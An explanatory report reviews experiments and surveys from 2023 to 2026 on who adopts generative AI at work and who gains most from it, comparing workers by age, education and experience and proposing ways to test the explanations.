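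Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced a GPT-3-based assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The increase was about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best and most experienced became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. The assistant suggested replies during each chat without being asked, so agents had little to learn before they could benefit.

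Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents with the tool did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. This could help explain why people new to a job would adopt AI, but it is a poor explanation for differences between workers in their 40s and those in their 50s, because most people in both groups have long been past that stage.

The third early experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave about half of them 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. Quality improved by about 43% for consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task and 17% for those who had scored above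 average, according to Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*.

The comparison between 43% and 17% is weaker than it looks, because it covers only consultants who had GPT-4 and measures their improvement from one task to the next. People who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help, partly because some of them were unlucky the first time. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, this effect alone removed half of the initial difference in grades. GPT-4 raised the quality of the consultants' work, but their quality scores were more spread out with it than without it. The standard deviation was 0.61 points with GPT-4 alone, 0.52 with GPT-4 and instructions on writing prompts, and 0.45 with neither. GPT-4 may have made the consultants' earlier skills matter less while creating new differences in how well they used the tool.

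### When more skilled people gain more

A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports that access to a GPT-4 business assistant had no clear average effect on small firms' revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

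The trial included 640 entrepreneurs, running anything from farms to internet cafés, and lasted about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School. Half could ask the assistant questions on WhatsApp, and the others received ordinary business-training guides. Struggling and more successful entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Those who were struggling were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the more successful ones tended to choose advice that suited their own business.

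This difference suggests that skill matters more when people have to judge AI's suggestions. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people could submit ChatGPT's answer unchanged and get a good grade. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which of several plausible suggestions would work for them, and a bad choice cost them money. If graduates make more decisions of that kind at work, they could gain more from AI than the writing experiment implies. But running a successful business isn't the same as having a degree, so the Kenyan trial is only indirect evidence about education.

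Results for software developers also conflict. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, with larger effects for less experienced developers. A 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers, while those early in their careers benefited little. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reviews both results. The larger study wasn't an experiment, so experienced developers may have gained more partly because they chose better occasions to use AI. Another possible explanation is that newer tools take on bigger pieces of work, which require more expertise to specify and check.

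All three early experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their exact numbers shouldn't be applied to current tools. The later studies also weaken the general claim that beginners and weaker workers gain the most. The Kenyan trial and the consulting experiment both used GPT-4 assistants, so better models can't be the only reason for the different results, and the kind of work seems to matter too.

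### A direct comparison by education

None of these experiments compared graduates with people who had less schooling. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues made that comparison in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, which reports an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. The more educated group had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary program, and the less educated group had finished high school but completed no more than half of such a program.

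Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without it, more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated ones. The assistant raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations for the more educated group and 1.24 for the less educated group, which reduced the gap to 0.14.

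This is strong evidence against the idea that graduates gain more from AI on any given task. If they did, the gap should have grown. The more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organized their work with it somewhat better, but the other participants still gained more from using it.

The assistant didn't replace all the advantages of schooling, however. When participants later answered questions about the problem without AI, the less educated among those who had used the assistant scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated. The task was also self-contained and required no knowledge of a particular firm or profession. The result may not hold for specialized jobs, where a graduate's training might be more useful for checking AI's work on, for example, a tax return or an engineering plan.

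### Time saved in Korea

The Korean survey covers ordinary work, although its users chose to adopt AI. Suh and Oh asked 1,835 of them how AI had changed the time they spent on each task and how much they produced. On average, generative AI had reduced their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The table shows the estimated differences after controls for occupation, industry and other characteristics, with margins of error in parentheses.

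| Compared with | Group | Difference in time saved (points) | Difference in output change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 50–59 | Ages 20–29 | +0.9 (−1.3 to 3.2) | +5.9 (1.6 to 10.2) |
| | Ages 30–39 | −0.7 (−1.9 to 0.6) | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.2) |
| | Ages 40–49 | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.2) | +3.5 (0.8 to 6.2) |
| | Ages 60–64 | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.1) | +2.8 (−0.8 to 6.4) |
| High school | Two- or three-year college | +1.8 (−0.2 to 3.8) | +1.4 (−1.9 to 4.6) |
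| | Four-year college | +0.9 (−0.2 to 2.0) | +3.2 (0.2 to 6.2) |
| | Master's degree | +0.4 (−1.4 to 2.1) | +2.7 (−1.8 to 7.2) |
| Ten fewer years of experience | Ten more years | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.3) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) |

Experience made the clearest difference to time saved. Workers with ten more years of experience saved about one percentage point less of their working time, or roughly 23 minutes less in a 40-hour week. This agrees with the early experiments, though Suh and Oh relied on workers' own estimates of their savings. Age made no clear difference among workers with the same experience, and neither did schooling.

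The output figures support that conclusion less well. Users under 50 reported larger increases in output than users in their 50s, and four-year graduates reported larger increases than people who stopped at high school. Part of the age difference may come from growing experience rather than AI. Suh and Oh asked users to compare their current output with their output before they used AI, and someone in their 20s may have become much better at the job in that time anyway. The regression controls for experience, but if it gives every year equal weight, it can miss the rapid improvement people make when they are new.

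That objection is less convincing for graduates. Their lead in output could be a real gain, but its margin of error only just excludes zero, and people with doctorates reported almost the same change as those who stopped at high school. Time saved and output were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. Suh and Oh think this is because many workers used the time they saved for leisure during the workday. Workers may value that leisure even if their employer gets no extra output, so time saved is probably the better measure for explaining adoption.

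### Why larger gains fit the age gap better than the education gap

If beginners gain the most from AI, that could help explain why younger workers adopted it first. Larger gains can't explain the education gap in the same way, because in the Argentine experiment the less educated group gained about one and a half times as much as the more educated group. If costs and jobs were the same, people with less education should be more likely to use AI for such a task, but in nearly every survey of whole populations they use it less.

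Graduates may have more reason to adopt AI because of the jobs they do, even if it helps them less on a given task. As Lichtinger points out, these experiments give everyone the same task, while people in real jobs do different ones. Suppose AI saves a third of a graduate's writing time and half of another worker's. If the graduate writes for 15 hours a week and the other worker writes for two, AI saves the graduate five hours a week and the other worker one, so the graduate has much more reason to adopt it. Lichtinger also cites his own research with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, which predicts larger productivity gains in occupations that require more expertise.

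Graduates may also face fewer obstacles to starting to use AI. They might find it easier to learn, have more freedom to use it, or have learned from an earlier task that suited it. The experiments can't show how important any of these is, because they largely remove the obstacles to starting.

Even for age, larger gains from AI can explain only part of the gap in use. The experiments compared people by skill or experience, not by age. In Denmark, older workers used ChatGPT less than younger ones with the same experience in the occupation. In Korea, less experienced users saved more time, but less experienced workers weren't more likely to use AI. Perhaps people don't know how much time AI would save them until they try it, or beginners have other obstacles, such as less freedom to choose how they work.

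The experiments are even harder to apply to real jobs because junior and senior workers do different tasks. In Lichtinger's example, a new lawyer may spend the day drafting memos while a partner meets clients. AI can then help with more of the new lawyer's work, even if it would save both of them the same amount of time on a memo. Some of the larger gains that beginners report could therefore come from the tasks their employers give them rather than from a lack of skill.

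### Telling workers about the benefits

In their first Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether workers fail to adopt AI because they underestimate it. They showed randomly chosen workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on their own job tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later. But the estimates had little effect on whether the workers planned to use ChatGPT, and no effect on whether they used it in those two weeks.

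Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that obstacles such as employers' rules and a need for training stopped people from acting on what they had learned. This fits another result from the survey, that only about 23% of workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task planned to use it in the next two weeks. For such tasks, 36% of people who had used ChatGPT before planned to use it, compared with 3% of those who never had.

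We would expect that large difference if getting started is difficult, but people who dislike AI or whose employers forbid it would also be more likely never to have tried it. The trial was also unlikely to have a large effect. Suppose the estimates convinced an extra 20% of workers that ChatGPT could halve their time on a task, and these workers behaved like those who already believed it. Only 23% of them would plan to use it, so planned use would rise by less than five percentage points. Two weeks may also be too short for someone to get permission or find a suitable occasion.

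Given this result, ignorance of the benefits is still unlikely to be the main cause of low use in these occupations. The result is weaker evidence about the age and education gaps, because Humlum and Vestergaard report responses by gender but not by age. Nearly everyone in the sample had already heard of ChatGPT, so information might do more for people who haven't, such as the Spanish non-users who didn't know these tools existed.

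### Letting people try the tool

Noy and Zhang's experiment also introduced people to ChatGPT, and it had a much larger effect on whether they used it. Two weeks later, 33% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their jobs in the past week, compared with 18% of the other participants. Among people who had never used it before the experiment, the shares were 26% and 9%. A single session therefore raised use among newcomers by about 17 percentage points, after helping them open an account, showing them how ChatGPT worked and letting them use it on a realistic task.

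The two trials don't establish that people need practice rather than information, because they differ in other ways. Noy and Zhang ran theirs in early 2023, when about 30% of their participants had never heard of ChatGPT. The session gave those people information as well as practice, and it got 92% of the ChatGPT group to sign up. The participants were willing to take part in an online experiment, and some may have had more freedom to use new software at work than Danish financial advisers did. The result for new users is also fairly uncertain, because it was only just statistically significant and the follow-up survey was still under way.

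Even so, the trial supports the idea that a small initial obstacle can keep people from using a tool they would find useful. It can't show whether that obstacle is greater for older or less educated workers, because everyone in the sample had a college degree and Noy and Zhang didn't report the effect on later use by age.

### Training people to use AI well

In the consulting experiment, some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received videos and documents about writing good prompts. On the shoe tasks, their work scored 5.86 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 alone and 4.38 for those without it. Access to GPT-4 raised scores much more than the training did, at least for this highly educated group.

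The other half of the consultants worked on a business problem that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Of those working without AI, 84% found the right answer, compared with 71% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting instructions. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but it suggests that brief instructions on prompting can make people trust AI too much. A newer model might solve this business problem, but the same risk would remain for any task beyond its abilities.

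This experiment couldn't show whether training increases adoption, because nearly all the consultants with access used GPT-4 at least once. Their firm had also hired them from top universities, and most were early in their careers. Prompting instructions might help a 55-year-old clerk more than a young consultant, or they might not help either very much.

Training could also teach people to judge AI's advice. David Holtz, one of the researchers in the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School of some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to choose among AI's suggestions. If so, mentoring might help weaker users gain more from AI even when they already know how to operate it, and so narrow a gap in performance without changing the gap in adoption.

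### What a better trial would vary

A trial to explain the age and education gaps would include older and younger workers, with and without degrees, who do similar jobs. It would separate access from practice, which Noy and Zhang's session combined. Workers would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would get a paid account and written permission to use it, another would get the same plus several hours of practice on their own work, and a control group would get neither. If the age gap shrank only among those who had practiced, the effort of learning the tool would be a likely cause. If an account and permission were enough to shrink it, the cause would be lack of access.

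The researchers would also need to measure how much each group gains from AI. After everyone had practiced using it, they could randomly choose which tasks each worker does with AI, then compare the time taken and the quality of the work with similar tasks done without it. Because the choice would be random, the results would include people who would never have used AI for those tasks.

The researchers could then measure the drawbacks of using AI by offering some workers randomly chosen weekly payments for using it. Suppose AI would save both older and younger non-users 50 minutes a week, but the typical older non-user starts only when the payment is worth another 30 minutes, while the typical younger one needs only 10. The drawbacks must then be equivalent to 80 minutes a week for the older worker and 60 for the younger one. Comparing the drawbacks with the time saved would show whether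 one group adopts AI sooner because it gains more or because it faces smaller drawbacks. The researchers would have to keep checking after the payments stopped, because some drawbacks may disappear once people have learned to use the tool.

Such a trial would need many more people than Noy and Zhang's. When researchers compare the effects in two equal halves of a sample, the margin of error for the difference is about twice as large as for the overall effect, so they would need four times as many participants to measure it as precisely. If the difference between older and younger workers were half as large as the overall effect, they would need about 16 times as many to detect it equally reliably.

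## Whether the gaps lasted as use spread, 2024 to 2026

The age gap should shrink if older workers were only slower to start, but last if something about being older keeps people from using AI. Telling these explanations apart requires surveys from different years, which by late 2026 covered about two years of rapid growth in AI use.

### Age, birth year and survey date

People who were 50 in 2024 were born around 1974, so a single survey from that year can't show whether a drop in use at 50 comes from reaching that age or from being born before the mid-1970s.

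A later survey can help distinguish between explanations, because people get older but their birth year stays the same. Suppose that in 2024 AI use was 30% among workers under 50 and 18% among those aged 50 to 64, and that by 2026 it had risen to 45% among workers younger than the age at which use drops. The table shows what the 2026 survey would find under three explanations.

| Reason for the drop | Aged 49 | Aged 51 | Aged 60 | Average, 50–64 |
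|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 45% | 45% | 33% | 34.6% |
| Age | 45% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Older workers started later | 45% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Over two years, the drop in use at age 50 moves to 52 if birth year is the cause, stays at 50 if age is the cause, and shrinks if older workers only started later. But surveys usually report people aged 50 to 64 as one group, and only two of that group's 15 birth years change in two years. The predictions of the first two explanations therefore differ by less than two percentage points in the last column, too little for a survey with 1,600 people in each age group to detect reliably.

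More surveys and exact ages would solve that problem but leave another. Suppose that use changes steadily with age, birth year and the date:

use = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year

Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives

use = (a − b) × age + (b + c) × survey year

Surveys can only reveal the two combinations in brackets. Suppose they show that use is one point lower for each extra year of age, and that it rises by six points a year among people of any given age. It could be that each year of age lowers use by a point, birth year makes no difference, and the technology spreads by six points a year. Or it could be that age makes no difference, each later birth year adds a point, and the technology spreads by five points a year. Both explanations predict the same results in every survey, so more surveys can't show which is right. Following the same people over time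 doesn't help either, because their ages rise in step with the calendar year.

Researchers therefore have to make an assumption about one of the three effects, such as that age itself makes no difference between 30 and 45. A sudden drop in use is easier to interpret than a steady decline, because steady effects can't produce a sudden drop. Researchers still have to assume that use grows at a similar pace at neighboring ages. If people in their early 50s catch up faster than people in their 60s, the drop will move to an older age and look like an effect of birth year.

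### Rising use in the United States

In the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues found that 45% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, up from 26.5% in late 2024. Correcting for users whom the screening question missed raises the 2024 rate to roughly 32%, so the real increase was probably closer to 13 points than to 18. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the rate at about 41% in November 2025, after the survey's strongest quarter of growth that year. Use outside work also rose, from 45.9% of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026).

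Another series of surveys shows use leveling off. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked about 25,000 American workers nearly the same question between December 2024 and March 2026. Use at work reached about 30% in early 2025 and then settled in the mid-to-high 30s. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares this series with two others, from Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey, which were both still rising toward 50%. A gap that remains after use stops growing is more likely to be permanent than one measured while use is still rising. Because two of the three series were still rising, the 2026 gaps were probably measured before growth had stopped.

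The Real-Time Population Survey would be the best source for tracking the gaps because it has asked workers the same question every quarter since August 2024, but its published results for 2026 concentrate on occupations and tasks. The St. Louis Fed's announcement of the survey's public data series, *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, mentions breakdowns by industry and occupation but none by age or education. The best repeated figures for age come from Pew.

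### Chatbot use by age in 2024 and 2026

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, compare Pew's February 2026 survey with one from 2024.

| Share of American adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Used chatbots, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Used chatbots daily, 2026 | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
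| Used chatbots for work, 2026 (employed adults) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |

The lead of adults under 30 over those aged 30 to 49 in chatbot use fell from 14 points to 5, partly because the younger group had fewer non-users left to convert. That can't be the whole reason, because the rise among people aged 30 to 49 equals about a third of that group's 2024 non-users, compared with about a quarter for adults under 30.

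A change in Pew's question may also have contributed. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but should not have in 2026. If young adults had tried chatbots and dropped them more often than older adults, the new wording alone would have reduced their lead.

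The gap between people aged 30 to 49 and those aged 50 to 64 grew from 16 percentage points to 19, although the ratio between their rates of use fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.5. The older group's rate in 2026 was almost the same as the younger group's in 2024, as we would expect if older people were taking up AI at the same pace but a year or two later.

Very little of the increase among people aged 50 to 64 can be due to younger users turning 50. People aged 48 and 49 in 2024 had joined the group by 2026, but at 2024 rates of use this would explain only about 2 points of the 17-point increase. The rest came mainly from people who began using chatbots in their 50s and 60s. Upbringing therefore can't have fixed whether someone uses AI, though it may have affected how soon they started.

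The age pattern for use at work in 2026 looks much like the one in the Real-Time Population Survey in 2024, with use level up to age 50 and lower after that. So it may not be new that the youngest workers don't lead workers in their 30s and 40s. Their lead in using chatbots for any purpose did change.

Younger users are still more confident with chatbots than older ones, but 56% of users aged 30 to 49 used them daily, compared with 47% of those under 30. Users aged 50 to 64 were about as likely as the youngest to use them daily, at 45%. Young adults may well find chatbots easier to use, as the digital-native account holds, but among people who already use them, greater confidence doesn't go with more frequent use.

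### Surveys in which the youngest workers trail

The youngest workers trailed older ones in two other surveys from the summer of 2026. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports a survey by Seramount, a talent services firm, of more than 1,800 white-collar employees at American companies with at least 500 workers. The share using AI in their current role was 58% among those aged 29 and under (Generation Z), 63% among millennials, 67% among Generation X and 60% among baby boomers.

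Generation X, roughly ages 46 to 61 in 2026, had the highest rate, and almost all of its members are digital immigrants in Prensky's terms. The differences are modest for a survey of this size. If it included 300 people from Generation Z and 500 from Generation X, the margin of error on the 9-point difference would be about 7 points. Generation Z probably trails Generation X in these companies, but the survey can't show whether it also trails baby boomers.

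The high rate for Generation X conflicts with the drop after 50 in Pew's figures. Seramount surveyed only office staff, which leaves out older people whose jobs don't suit AI. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because older Danes used ChatGPT less than younger colleagues in the same office occupations in 2023. Large companies may have narrowed the gap since then by providing AI and encouraging its use. Seramount also asked about AI in general, and Generation X includes people in their late 40s, who are too young to be part of Pew's drop.

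Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) conducted the second survey for Northeastern University and reported it in *AI and Time at Work*. It covered 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers. Among workers aged 25 to 44, 39% used AI for their job at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 28% of those aged 45 to 64 and 25% of those aged 18 to 24.

A fixed threshold of one hour makes the youngest group look worse, because many people under 25 work part-time. At the average saving in the Korean survey, 3.8% of working time, someone would have to work about 26 hours a week to save one hour. The survey also used an online sample that people chose to join, as many of the earlier surveys did.

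Neither result shows that the age gap has reversed since 2024. Seramount surveyed a much narrower group than the 2024 national surveys did, and Lazer and colleagues' age figures describe savings rather than use. The two surveys are better evidence that younger workers' lead isn't universal than that it has recently disappeared.

### Why young workers might use AI less

Many young workers have jobs in which AI is of little use. Lazer and colleagues found that 20% of workers in hospitality or service saved at least an hour a week, compared with 50% in professional services. If, for example, 60% of workers under 25 and 30% of those aged 25 to 44 had jobs like those in hospitality or service, and the rest had jobs like those in professional services, 32% of the younger group and 41% of the older group would save at least an hour. That 9-point gap would be a good part of the actual 14-point gap,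 even if age made no difference within either kind of job.

Industry is a weaker explanation for the Seramount results, which cover only white-collar staff. Seniority may matter more there. Lazer and colleagues found that time savings rose steeply with seniority, which we would not expect if beginners gained the most. Managers may have more freedom to decide how they work, and newer tools that take on whole projects may suit people who already know how to assign and check work. Young employees in the Seramount survey were also less likely to think that AI made them more efficient. Only 30% thought so, compared with about half of older employees. These are beliefs rather than measured gains, but people decide whether to use a tool based on what they believe about it.

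Stigma could also discourage young workers. In the Seramount survey, 22% of Generation Z feared that other people would doubt their abilities if they used AI, compared with 10% of both millennials and Generation X and 8% of baby boomers. The fear has some basis. Lin describes four experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, in which more than 4,400 participants judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than other employees. The penalty was no larger for young employees, but Reif suggests it may hurt them more because they have no long record of good work to offset it.

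This worry probably has a limited effect on AI use. Young workers were only 12 percentage points more likely than millennials to have it, so if half of those additional workers avoided AI, the share of young workers using it would fall by 6 points. Many professionals also worry about being judged for using AI too little. In a survey of 3,001 professionals by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, 48% had that concern, while 20% worried about being judged for using AI.

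Stigma may affect whether young workers report using AI, as well as whether they use it. Only 27% of Generation Z felt comfortable acknowledging using AI for a task, compared with about half of older employees. If one in ten young users hid their use from the survey, the true rate of use among young workers would be 64% rather than the reported 58%, slightly above the reported rate for millennials.

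Young adults are also the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of those under 30 expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 to 39% in the older groups. They were the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally, at 37%, and one in five thought chatbots hurt their creativity. Their concern had continued to rise by June, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

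This wariness probably doesn't keep many of them from using AI, since the most pessimistic age group also has the highest rate of chatbot use. Using AI may even cause some of the worry. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used generative AI estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing their job to it within two years, compared with 18% for other workers. Among users with similar jobs and backgrounds, those who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates about 3 percentage points higher. The comparison can't show whether the use or the worry came first, but it fits poorly with the idea that frightened workers avoid AI.

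Wariness may have more influence on how hard young workers try to learn AI skills. In the Seramount survey, 18% of Generation Z wanted to develop their AI skills, compared with 36% of millennials, 46% of Generation X and 43% of baby boomers. Some young people may feel they already have the skills, as their confidence in the Pew survey suggests.

### The education gap

Education still made a large difference in 2026. Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of workers with a graduate degree used AI for their job at least once a month, compared with 30% of high school graduates. The shares saving at least an hour a week were 59% and 20%.

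Most of that gap in time savings comes from the difference in use. Among monthly users, about 80% of those with graduate degrees and 67% of high school graduates saved an hour or more. If high school graduates had used AI at the same rate as people with graduate degrees, and 67% of those users had still saved an hour or more, 49% of all high school graduates would have saved that much, and the gap would have been 10 points instead of 39.

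Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a similar divide from a June Ipsos survey of 1,533 American adults in the workforce. In the survey, 80% of college graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never did. The second group is poorer as well as less educated, so the comparison probably overstates the role of schooling. College graduates were also more likely to think AI would help them and improve their job, at 46% compared with 19% of workers with a high school education.

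The education gap seems to have grown in proportion to use. In Hartley and colleagues' December 2024 survey, nearly 50% of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with roughly 20% of those with a high school diploma or some college. The ratio, about 2.5, was the same in the Northeastern survey a year and a half later. If less educated workers were only starting later, the ratio should have fallen as use spread, as it did between the age groups in Pew's surveys.

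This evidence is only suggestive, because the two education comparisons come from different surveys. The less educated group in 2024 also included people with some college, who tend to use AI more than those who stopped at high school. Without them, the 2024 ratio would have been larger, so the gap may have narrowed somewhat. A firmer test would compare the same education groups in the same survey in both years.

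Differences between jobs are one reason for the education gap to last. In the Ipsos survey, 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers used AI at least monthly. But even if everyone with a graduate degree had a white-collar job and every high school graduate had a blue-collar one, those rates would produce a gap of 33 points, less than the 44 in the Northeastern survey. The surveys aren't perfectly comparable, but this suggests that much of the gap comes from differences within the two categories, either between white-collar jobs or between people in the same job.

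The American Job Quality Study, which Gallup conducts with two nonprofit partners, also links AI use to better jobs. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the study's finding that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. Employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, but *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) notes that they were already more likely to hold good jobs. Comparing users with non-users would therefore attribute to AI some advantages that came from the job, as with computers and pencils in the 1990s.

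### What a lasting education gap means for each explanation

The age gap narrowed more than the education gap, most clearly among people under 50. In that group, young adults lost most of their lead in chatbot use and had no lead in use at work, while graduates stayed well ahead. Age still matters, because use still drops after 50.

This is hard to explain if youth and schooling both work by making new tools easier to learn, because both advantages should then fade once most people have learned to use a chatbot. In Nelson and Phelps's model, an advantage can last while the technology keeps improving, but then young people should keep theirs too. The explanation also requires either that something offsets young workers' advantage, such as junior jobs or stigma, or that schooling does more than make learning easier.

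The digital-native explanation depends on the drop in AI use after age 50, which would put the generational break in the mid-1970s rather than around 1980. Later surveys can test this. Everyone aged 50 to 54 in 2029 was under 50 in 2024, so if the explanation is right, people in their early 50s should by then use AI about as much as people in their 40s, and use should drop at around 55 instead. If use still drops at 50, age is a better explanation than birth year.

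Being close to retirement could explain low use among workers in their 60s, but not why more than 40% of baby boomers in the Seramount survey wanted to improve their AI skills, compared with only 18% of the youngest workers. New beginners arrive every year, so if beginners gain most from AI, their lead should have lasted, unless their employers give them less freedom to use it or they fear for their reputations.

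We would expect the education gap to last if graduates gain more from AI. But less educated people gained more on the same task in the Argentine experiment, so graduates' larger gains would have to come from the work they do. That explanation is hard to separate from one based on jobs, which accounts for both gaps more easily. Most graduates stay in office work throughout their careers, while a 23-year-old in a junior or service job may have a more senior one at 35. If jobs are the main reason for low use among the youngest workers, people who are 23 now should use AI more as they move up, even if the tools don't improve or become easier for them to use.
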